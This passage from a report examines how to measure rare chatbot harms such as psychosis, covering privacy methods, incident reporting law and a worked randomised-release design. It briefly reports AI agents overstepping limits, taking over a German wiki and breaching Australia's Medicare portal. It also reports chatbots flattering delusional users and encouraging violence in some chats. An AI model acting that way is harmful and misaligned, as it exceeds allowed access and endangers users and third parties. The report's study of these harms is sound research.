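Nicholas thinks it is still uncertain whether secure rooms and similar techniques protect privacy well enough. If researchers can't see the text at all, they can't check a grader's flags by reading the flagged text, which matters when most flags for a rare event may be false.

**Queries** would work much as Sentinel does with insurers' records. Each developer would run the same program on its own logs and return only the number of cases and the exposure for each age group, model version and month. Researchers could then compare versions or combine results from several developers. All the developers would have to use the same grader, or a difference between two chatbots might only reflect a difference in the graders' error rates. Someone who uses two chatbots would be counted twice in the total number of users. Researchers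 would still need a way to check that each developer had included all its logs.

**Differential privacy** adds random noise to an answer so that one person's data can barely affect it. A number called ε sets the strength of the protection. For any possible answer, and any one person,

P(answer with the person's data) ≤ e^ε × P(same answer without it)

The reverse must hold too. A smaller ε gives stronger protection but requires more noise. For a count of people, the usual method adds noise with a standard deviation of √2/ε, or about 1.4 when ε is 1. If 100 users came to harm, this noise hardly matters, because chance alone typically shifts such a count by about 10.

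Each further answer reveals a little more about the same people. To keep the total ε at 1 over 50 questions, the simplest approach is to give each question an ε of 0.02. This raises the standard deviation of the noise to about 71, which makes a count of 100 almost useless. Counting conversations instead of people also requires more noise, 300 times as much if one user may contribute up to 300 conversations. Differential privacy therefore suits a few questions chosen in advance better than frequent monitoring of many small groups.

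**Donated data** come from users who download their conversations or install a browser extension that copies them. Users consent, but those who were harmed may be much more willing to donate. If 1 in 10,000 users suffers a harm, and those users are 20 times as likely to donate, the rate among donors will be about 1 in 500. Donations are more useful for learning whether a person's heavy chatbot use began before or after their first symptoms than for estimating how common a harm is.

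Companies can also block data donations. Facebook shut down a New York University project in which volunteers shared the political advertisements they saw, saying its privacy agreement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required it to. The FTC disagreed and accused Facebook of using the agreement as a pretext. Nicholas wants lawmakers to protect researchers who collect AI conversations with users' consent.

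**Public conversation sets** such as WildChat are available without a developer's cooperation. The replay studies showed that these conversations can help forecast how often a model will misbehave, but they contain no diagnoses.

Researchers could probably study misbehaviour rates with queries alone. To study psychosis or suicide, they would need logs linked to medical records, which would require a secure room or a large group of volunteers who share both.

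### What reports can show without logs

Researchers without access to logs often use incident databases, which mostly collect news stories. Mengesha and colleagues explain that, as with reports of drug reactions, a rising count of incidents may reflect wider use or fuller reporting rather than greater risk.

Their own example shows how misleading a count can be. They searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. The estimated number rose from 2 in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. The 2025 estimate comes from only 12 database entries. Six described individual cases, three described safety tests, and the other three, which each covered many people, probably account for nearly all of the increase. One of those three drew on a statement by OpenAI about its users, so a company's decision to publish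 a number can greatly increase the count.

Mengesha and colleagues recommend estimating harm and exposure separately, and giving no answer if the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. To estimate exposure, they often have to combine surveys and other indirect sources.

Stein and colleagues suggest that governments measure exposure by asking companies for the number of users, the total volume of use, and how much of that use occurs in each region, in each industry, or for purposes such as therapy. Officials could then link these figures to incidents. Suppose two chatbots each have 20 reports of harm from therapy-like conversations, but one had 100 million such conversations and the other 10 million. The second chatbot's reported rate is ten times as high, which is a good reason to investigate it first. British law already lets the country's statistics office require data from businesses.

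Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, propose a method that needs less information. Their aim is to find groups of users who suffer more harm than others, using this relationship:

group's share of reports / group's share of users = relative risk × relative reporting

Relative risk is the group's risk divided by the average user's risk. Relative reporting is the number of reports per case in the group, divided by the same number for all users. Suppose people aged 18 to 24 make up 20% of a chatbot's users but submit 45% of the reports of delusions. Their share of reports is then 2.25 times their share of users. If they submit at most 1.5 times as many reports per case as the average user, their risk must be at least 2.25 / 1.5 = 1.5 times the average.

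Dai, Gradu and colleagues also test the data as reports arrive. A simplified version starts with a score of 1 and asks whether the group's true share of reports is above 30%, which is 1.5 times its share of users. Each report from the group multiplies the score by 1.5, and each other report multiplies it by 0.786. If the true share is 30%, the average multiplier is

0.3 × 1.5 + 0.7 × 0.786 = 1

The score then does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200. An analyst who watches ten groups and raises an alarm at 200 therefore has at most a 5% chance of any false alarm. If the true share is 45%, the score typically reaches 200 after about 106 reports. The published method uses the same principle but adjusts the multipliers as it goes.

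The researchers applied their tests to VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. The tests raised an alarm for men aged 18 to 29 after 34 to 111 reports, depending on the type of test and the size of the excess it was set to detect. These alarms would have come between 22 February and 20 April 2021. This was a favourable case, because the researchers already knew which reaction to examine, and they allowed a 10% chance of a false alarm.

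For chatbots, the method would need each group's share of users but not the total number of users, and a developer could publish those shares with little risk to privacy. The method can't detect a harm that affects every group equally. A group may also have a higher risk for reasons unrelated to chatbots. For example, psychosis often begins in early adulthood, so young people would probably submit more than their share of reports even if chatbots had no effect.

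All these methods depend on people being willing to report. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, reviewed US reporting systems for health, transport and digital security. They recommend requiring AI developers to report a short list of severe events and letting anyone report lesser harms voluntarily. A broader duty might overwhelm regulators with unimportant reports. They would also send reports to existing agencies where possible, such as the FDA for AI in medical devices.

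Legal protection can encourage people to report. People who report near misses to the US aviation system, for example, have some immunity from official penalties. Similar protection for AI developers would remove one reason not to report, but it could make it harder for injured users to hold a company responsible.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act treats high-risk systems separately from general-purpose models. Articles 72 and 73 require companies that provide high-risk systems to monitor them after release and report serious incidents. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed the high-risk rules, according to the law firm Cooley. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the new dates are 2 December 2027 for most such systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

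The draft form for these reports, the European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has fields for when the incident happened, when someone detected it and when the company realised it had to report it. Analysts could use these dates to measure the delays between these events.

The delay does not affect Article 55, which covers the models behind the most popular chatbots. The article requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for possible large-scale harm, to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The Office has been able to enforce this duty since 2 August 2026.

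A voluntary code of practice gives more detail on incident reporting. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the companies that signed it, and says Meta did not. Companies that follow the code must first report an incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on its severity (Future of Life Institute, 2025). They must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the problem.

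OpenAI filed a serious-incident report with the Commission after its agents took over a German wiki. Hennis (2026) argues in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the event did not clearly meet the legal definition, since nobody died, critical infrastructure kept working and there was no obvious serious damage to property. Reporting doubtful cases helps regulators, but it makes counts harder to compare across companies, because a company that reports them will seem more dangerous than one that does not.

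Hennis also points out that the code requires companies to consider near misses when they reassess risks, although the Act doesn't mention them. This could create a larger set of events to study, but companies would hold the records. Mengesha and colleagues note that no rule requires the authorities to combine or publish the incident reports they receive. The Act and the code require monitoring but don't specify how to analyse the data.

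The Commission can request more information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred and where the EU was affected. These questions cover incidents but not exposure. Individuals can use the AI Office's complaints tool, but it does not accept complaints about the duties of general-purpose model developers, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Employees of those developers can report problems anonymously through a separate tool.

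California's frontier-model law, SB 53, applies to only a handful of developers and covers catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control over a model. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 2027. A single user's psychosis would fall far below the thresholds in these laws. Mengesha and colleagues say that neither law requires companies to make their reports public.

Laws on companion chatbots come closer to covering such harms. California's SB 243, as signed in October 2025, requires operators to tell the state each year, starting in July 2027, how many times they referred users to crisis services. Like other counts of reports, that number could rise without an increase in risk. New York's companion law requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts but does not require a similar yearly count.

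The EU's Digital Services Act is the most promising of these laws for exposure data. It requires online platforms and search engines to publish their average number of monthly users in the EU. Under Article 40, those with more than 45 million must also share certain data with researchers. Nicholas notes that a chatbot might count as a search engine under the Act, but that its conversations might count as private messages, which would exclude them from Article 40.

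| Law | What companies must provide | Does it give a denominator? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Reports of serious incidents | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Monitoring and reports of serious incidents, after the delay | Perhaps within the company, but not for the public |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Reports of the most severe incidents | No |
| California's SB 243 | Yearly number of crisis referrals | No |
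| EU Digital Services Act | Monthly EU users, and data for researchers from the largest services | Yes, for services it covers |

A monthly total is still a crude denominator because it doesn't show how much time people spent with a chatbot, which version they used or how many were already ill.

### Assessors inside the companies

Some outside researchers now work within the companies. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI described agreements with METR and three other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). The four organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

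Such assessors could check whether a developer had counted harms correctly without any conversations leaving the company. But employee-level access may not include users' conversations, and OpenAI's assessors each work within an agreed scope. For a pooled study, that scope would have to include usage logs and the number of users. The redaction rules also matter, because a company might consider its usage figures confidential. If a report gave the number of harmed users but not the total number of users, readers could not calculate the rate of harm, which is also a limitation of incident databases.

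### The Medicare breach and the cost of delay

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

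The government heard about the breach at least nine weeks after it happened, counting from the last day of June to the first day of September. During that time, officials could not investigate the breach or warn the operators of similar systems. The EU code's longest deadline for a first report is 15 days, although it would apply only to an incident that met the definition of a serious incident.

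A similar delay would greatly weaken the statistical monitoring of a rare harm. In the earlier MaxSPRT example, weekly tests raised an alarm at week 10, after eight cases where 2.5 were expected. If every report had arrived nine weeks late, the alarm would have come at week 19. If cases had continued at the same rate, the product would have harmed about five more people in those nine weeks.

Late reports can also make a new model look safer than an old one. Developers know almost immediately how many people use a new version, but reports of harm may arrive months later. If analysts divide the cases reported so far by all the use so far, the newest version may appear to have the lowest rate because it has the most cases still unreported. To avoid this, they can compare versions after the same length of follow-up, or estimate from past delays how many reports have yet to arrive.

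## A pooled study of one rare chatbot harm, worked through

A developer could test whether a new version of its chatbot causes more psychosis than the old one by combining a randomised release with health records, logs and data on earlier versions. In this illustrative design, which nobody has run, the study would compare how often users of each version have a first episode of psychosis diagnosed by a doctor. It could detect a risk that the new version adds, but not one that both versions share. For example, if each version doubles the risk compared with using no chatbot, the risk ratio between them is 1.

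### The background rate

*International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17* (Jongsma, Turner and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 177 studies and estimated a pooled rate of 26.6 new cases per 100,000 person-years (22.0 to 31.7). Rates differed between studies far more than chance would explain, so no single figure fits every population. The examples here use a round 50 per 100,000, which is plausible for a young or urban population. In south-east London, *Change in incidence rates for psychosis in different ethnic groups* found a rate of 63.1, up from 49.4 about ten years earlier. If the true rate is closer to the review's, the study needs nearly twice as many users as it would at 50 per 100,000.

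Because background rates change, the developer should compare two groups over the same period instead of comparing the years before and after a release. Among Ontarians aged 14 to 20, the incidence of psychotic disorders rose from 62.5 to 99.7 per 100,000, according to the University of Ottawa's *More Ontarians are being diagnosed with psychosis*. HealthDay's *Incidence of psychotic disorders higher in more recent birth cohorts* (2026) gives the period as 1997 to 2023, and ChatGPT was released only at the end of 2022. A developer who compared teenagers before and after that release could easily blame chatbots for part of a trend that began long before them.

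### Why an ordinary trial is too small

The trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab followed 981 participants for 28 days, or about 75 person-years. At the assumed background rate, we would expect 0.04 cases of psychosis. Even if ChatGPT had multiplied the risk by ten, the trial would have had a 69% chance of seeing no cases. By the rule of three, a trial of this size with no cases could rule out only rates above 4% a year, which is 80 times the background rate.

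Detecting a doubling of the risk over a year would take about 47,000 people per group, according to the sample-size formula for two groups. The trial's participants each received $100 for completing four weeks. At that rate, paying 94,000 people for the first four weeks would cost $9.4 million.

### Releasing a new version by lottery

Developers already run something similar. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company tries a promising model on a small number of users in an A/B test before a full release. The company compares the versions by users' ratings, preferences and how much they use the chatbot. A developer could turn such a test into a safety trial by making it larger and also measuring medical outcomes.

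Suppose chance assigns one million users to the new version and another million to the old one for three months. Each group contributes 250,000 person-years, so we would expect 125 cases in each if the versions are equally safe. The smallest ratio R that the study can detect with 80% power is approximately the solution of

ln R = 2.8 × √(1/E + 1/(E × R))

Here E is the expected number of cases on the old version, and 2.8 is the sum of the two z-values from the sample-size formula. With E = 125, R is about 1.4, which means about 50 extra cases on the new version.

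This assumes that researchers learn of every diagnosis. In practice, they can count only the users whose accounts they can match to health records:

| Share of users with linked records | Expected cases per group | Smallest detectable ratio | Upper bound if both groups have equal numbers of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 125 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 62.5 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 20% | 25 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 5% | 6.25 | 3.5 | 3.0 |

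The last column shows how much a clean result would reassure a regulator. With 20% linkage, the study could just meet the FDA's old limit of 1.8 for diabetes drugs, and with full linkage it could meet the 1.3 limit. With 5% linkage, it would detect a true doubling of risk less than a third of the time.

A bigger release could make up for poor linkage. With a linked share of 5%, the developer would need 20 million users in each group to get back to 125 cases. A release that large is possible, since ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*). But raising the linked share from 5% to 50% would add as many cases as a tenfold increase in users, without exposing more people to a version whose safety is in doubt.

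### Consent and ethics

For the main comparison, researchers need to know only which version each person had, when they had it and whether a doctor diagnosed psychosis. They don't need anyone's conversations, so this is much less intrusive than linking chat logs to medical records, and more people might agree to it.

The developer should ask for consent before the lottery. If it asks afterwards, someone who has become suspicious or delusional while using the new version may refuse, and the study will lose the cases it is looking for. Asking first keeps the two groups comparable, although the result applies only to the kinds of people who agree.

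Phang and colleagues obtained explicit consent to analyse each participant's data. For *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson and colleagues, 2026), an ethics board let researchers search existing patient notes at Vanderbilt University Medical Center without the patients' consent. A similar waiver could bring linkage close to 100%. But the Vanderbilt team used only the hospital's own notes, and an ethics board might reasonably be stricter about matching notes to a company's user accounts.

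The study should also count relapses and hospital admissions as a second outcome. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports that 28 of the 215,712 Vanderbilt patients who had received mental health care had AI psychosis, and 11 of the 28 were not in their first episode. A study that counts only first episodes would miss such patients.

A developer can defend assigning a possibly harmful version by lottery if it was going to release that version to everyone anyway. The lottery then adds no risk for the users who get the version and postpones the risk for everyone else. But if the developer already has good reason to suspect harm, it should fix the version first. Staff who see a user in crisis must try to help, whichever group the user is in, even if this makes the harm harder to measure.

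### A precedent from malaria vaccination

Health authorities in Africa have already used a staged release to investigate rare harms, after a large trial of the malaria vaccine RTS,S raised a concern about meningitis. *Safety profile of the RTS,S/AS01 malaria vaccine in infants and children* reports that, among children who entered the trial at 5 to 17 months of age, there were 11 and 10 cases of meningitis in the two vaccine groups and 1 in the control group. The three groups were about the same size.

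*Feasibility, safety, and impact of the RTS,S/AS01E malaria vaccine* (Asante, Mathanga and colleagues, 2024) describes the pilot that followed in Ghana, Kenya and Malawi. The countries divided their pilot regions into 158 areas, which were randomly assigned to introduce the vaccine in 2019 or to wait. Over about two years, more than 650,000 children received at least one dose. The rate of hospital admission for meningitis in the vaccine areas was 0.63 times that in the comparison areas (0.22 to 1.79).

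About a quarter of eligible children in the vaccine areas had not received even a first dose, which dilutes any effect of the vaccine in a comparison between areas. If the vaccine multiplied the risk of meningitis by ten, the ratio between areas would be about 0.25 + 0.75 × 10 = 7.75, far above the upper bound. If it doubled the risk, the ratio would be about 1.75, just inside the interval. The pilot therefore ruled out a harm as large as the original signal suggested, but it did not rule out a doubling of the risk.

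A chatbot developer could copy this design by releasing a new version in some regions first. Researchers would then compare total diagnoses by region, without linking anyone's account to their diagnosis. These totals would dilute the effect because they include people who don't use the chatbot. If 30% of residents use it and the new version multiplies their risk by 1.4, the diagnosis rate would be only 1.12 times as high in the regions with the new version. Detecting this in three months would take about 9 million residents in each set of regions, and more if psychosis rates in different regions rise and fall separately.

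The delay can also harm people. Deaths among eligible children were 9% lower in the areas with the malaria vaccine, but comparison areas in Kenya did not get it until March 2023 (*The Malaria Vaccine Implementation Programme reduced clinical malaria in Kenya*). Waiting three months for a new chatbot version does most users little harm, unless the new version fixes a dangerous fault in the old one.

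### Comparing chat logs with treatment records

A trial must collect the text of conversations, as well as diagnoses, to show how a conversation affects an illness. In January 2026, UCSF announced a joint study with Stanford University that would compare patients' chat logs with their mental health history and treatment records. By the autumn, according to UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*, the UCSF team was inviting patients at UCSF's psychiatric clinics to send in their logs.

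The researchers will look for markers of illness, such as changes in the words people use or in how much they write. Karthik Sarma, who leads the work at UCSF, hopes some markers will predict a crisis, so that companies could restrict a user's access or alert a child's parents. The team is also developing a questionnaire on problematic chatbot use, with questions such as whether people can still complete tasks without a chatbot and whether they prefer its company to that of friends or family.

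Because all the participants are psychiatric patients, the study can't show how often chatbots cause psychosis, but it could supply the markers that a larger trial needs.

Sarma also suggests that a chatbot might bring on an episode earlier in someone who would have had one anyway. If the new version in the illustrative trial brought every episode forward by a month, the first three months would include four months' worth of cases, and the ratio would be 1.33. Over a full year it would be only 1.08. Researchers would need the longer follow-up to tell earlier episodes from additional ones.

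### Surrogate outcomes in the logs

A surrogate outcome is an early measurement that stands in for the harm itself. In this study, it could be the share of users whose messages a grader flags for signs of psychosis. OpenAI has estimated that share at about 0.07% a week, which would be about 700 users in each group of a million. Counts that large would be enough to detect a 16% increase in a single week, without health records.

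But flags can rise without a rise in illness. A version that encourages people to describe their symptoms and see a doctor could increase flags while reducing harm, and one that refuses to discuss delusions could reduce flags while users take the same delusions to another chatbot. OpenAI made a related mistake with its excessively flattering update to GPT-4o. A/B tests suggested that users liked the update, and OpenAI released it even though some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

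Before relying on a surrogate, researchers have to show that flagged users are more likely to become ill than similar users without flags. They can't show this with the logs that Moore and colleagues studied, because those logs include no healthy users. Futurism's *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* reports that more than 70% of the chatbots' messages contained flattery or excessive agreement, but the share may be similar in healthy users' chats.

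Even a marker that predicts illness in individuals may mislead a developer who is comparing versions. Researchers also have to show that a version's effect on flags predicts its effect on diagnoses. Each randomised release with linked records provides only one such comparison, so showing this would take many releases. Until then, a sharp rise in flags is a good reason to pause a release, but an unchanged rate is weak evidence of safety.

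### Borrowing from earlier versions

If the developer runs a similar trial for every update, it can use the earlier results to steady the latest one. Partial pooling pulls the new version's log ratio towards the average for previous updates. The weight on the new version's own result is

weight = τ² / (τ² + SE²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true effects from one update to the next. Suppose previous updates made no difference on average, and the latest trial, with 20% linkage, finds 50 cases on the new version and 25 on the old:

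| Assumed variation between updates (τ) | Weight on the new result | Estimated ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No pooling | 100% | 2.0 (1.2–3.2) |
| 0.5 | 81% | 1.7 (1.1–2.7) |
| 0.2 | 40% | 1.3 (1.0–1.8) |

Pooling protects the developer from overreacting to a chance cluster. But it is dangerous when an update really differs from the others, as the flattering version of GPT-4o did, because a history of harmless updates then hides the problem. The developer should therefore also publish the unpooled result and use it to decide whether to stop the release.

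### When to stop

The developer shouldn't wait three months if the harm is already clear. If the versions are equally safe and the groups are the same size, each new case is equally likely to come from either group. The developer can therefore keep the same kind of running score as Dai, Gradu and colleagues, multiplying it by 1.167 for each case on the new version and by 0.833 for each case on the old one. Stopping the release if the score reaches 20 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%.

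These multipliers suit a true ratio of 1.4. With that ratio and complete linkage, the score would typically reach 20 after about 215 cases, or just over nine weeks. If the true ratio were 2, it would take about 71 cases, or two and a half weeks. With 5% linkage, collecting those 71 cases would take almost a year.

### Adding people who chose their version

Some users outside the lottery will choose the new version themselves. Their records are plentiful but may be confounded, because someone who is becoming manic may be more likely to try the latest chatbot. A bias term lets analysts use these records without fully trusting them.

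Suppose the trial finds 35 cases on the new version and 25 on the old, and records of people who chose their version give a ratio of 1.8 with a standard error of 0.05 on the log scale:

| Analysis | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Trial alone | 1.4 (0.8–2.3) |
| Naive pooling | 1.8 (1.6–2.0) |
| Bias term with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3 | 1.6 (1.1–2.3) |
| Bias term with mean 0.3 and standard deviation 0.3 | 1.4 (0.9–2.0) |

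The strength of the evidence for harm depends on whether analysts expect the records to exaggerate it. They can check by comparing psychosis rates in the months before the release between people who later chose the new version and people who didn't. The new version can't have caused those earlier cases, so a higher rate in the first group would reveal confounding.

The developer should include all its users, not only those who seek emotional support. Etienne Brisson, founder of the Human Line Project, told Mills Rodrigo that of the conversations the project has collected that ended in delusion or psychosis, only about 5% began with someone seeking therapy.

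### Where the design breaks down

Developers update chatbots too often for a three-month trial. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, roughly one every ten weeks. It began withdrawing the flattering update four days after starting to release it. Only five or six cases of psychosis would occur by chance among a million users in four days, so a trial based on diagnoses would have shown almost nothing. The developer could keep one group on an old version for longer, but those users would also go without safety fixes.

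The mix of users also changes, so this year's result may not apply if more teenagers join next year. Average results can also hide a risk to one age group. If a tenth of the users are aged 14 to 20 and their background rate is the 100 per 100,000 seen in Ontario, we would expect 25 cases among them in each group. With complete linkage, the study could detect nothing smaller than a doubling of their risk.

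People who use several chatbots make the measured difference in risk smaller. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* that 35% of participants in the OpenAI–MIT trial had used other assistants more than a few times a week. If these people get half the added risk, a ratio of 1.4 falls to 1.33, and the study needs about 40% more cases. One company's log doesn't record its users' activity on other chatbots.

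Slow harms are a bigger problem. In *Treated Incidence of Psychotic Disorders in the Multinational EU-GEI Study*, half of the patients had been psychotic for more than 8 weeks before treatment, and a quarter for more than 35 weeks. By a rough calculation, only about 40% of the cases that doctors diagnose during a three-month release would have begun after it started. A true ratio of 1.4 would look like about 1.2, and the sequential test would take much longer to stop the release. Researchers can keep counting diagnoses after the three months, but the groups no longer differ in exposure once everyone has the new version.

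Users' health records also leave out harm to other people. In the logs Moore and colleagues studied, chatbots discouraged violence in only 16.7% of cases where users expressed violent thoughts, and encouraged or facilitated it in a third, according to Folhapress' *Chatbots podem alimentar delírios típicos de surto psicótico, diz estudo inédito* (2026). One user described plans to attack employees of an AI company. If a user carried out such an attack, the victims' injuries would be in records that nobody had linked to the chatbot. Police and court records might help, but few such crimes would occur in a group of a million users.

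Finally, no study of this type can rule out a catastrophe that must not happen even once. Suppose a failure would kill thousands of people. After a billion conversations without it, the rule of three still allows a rate of up to 3 in a billion, so a service with a billion conversations a month could expect up to three such disasters a month. Developers have to prevent these failures by studying near misses, testing what a model can do and limiting its access to dangerous tools.

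### The dispute over treating AI like a drug

Several researchers want to monitor AI in much the same way as drugs. Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues (2024) propose adapting drug-safety monitoring methods to AI in healthcare and beyond. Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, consider drug surveillance the closest model for harms that build up over months, such as emotional dependence. They want outside evaluators to keep testing after release and to take the user's age into account, because developers tend to test for a typical adult.

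Bockting, Vasilakos and Figueroa (2026), in *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives*, go further and call for a public register of adverse events, independent trials with enough participants, and scientific evaluation of popular chatbots before release, as for high-risk medical devices. They criticise the launch of a therapy chatbot that its maker had tested on 50,000 users without a randomised trial. That many people would have about six cases of psychosis over three months even without using the chatbot, so a test with no comparison group could not have revealed even a large increase.

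For psychosis, a monitored release is more practical than a trial before release. Few developers could recruit 94,000 volunteers for a year, and the result would apply to a version they had probably replaced by then. Smaller trials before release are still useful for common harms such as dependence.

There are good objections to comparing chatbots with drugs, since a drug is a fixed compound, whereas a chatbot changes every few weeks and responds differently to each person. But health agencies already monitor a product that changes often, the flu vaccine, which manufacturers update almost every year. A trial can also randomise users who will have different experiences, because randomisation requires only that chance decides who gets which version. Frequent updates do limit how long a result stays useful, and partial pooling only partly solves this.

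Doctors don't prescribe chatbots, so medical records rarely show who used one. Developers know who used which version, but researchers would need access to their data, which a regulator could require.

Chatbots also have many uses unrelated to health. Rules designed for medicines could delay a tool that people mostly use to write emails or code, and an approval process might protect large companies from smaller competitors. These are serious objections to requiring medical approval for every update, but they are much weaker against a staged release, in which most users wait no more than a few months. Regulators could also require staged releases only for the most widely used chatbots.

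The comparison with drugs is least convincing for deliberate misuse and for agents that act on their own. Unlike a drug's side effects, misuse can become more common when someone posts instructions for it, and an agent, unlike a drug, can break into a computer system. Past rates are a poor guide to such harms, so developers need security measures as well as monitoring.
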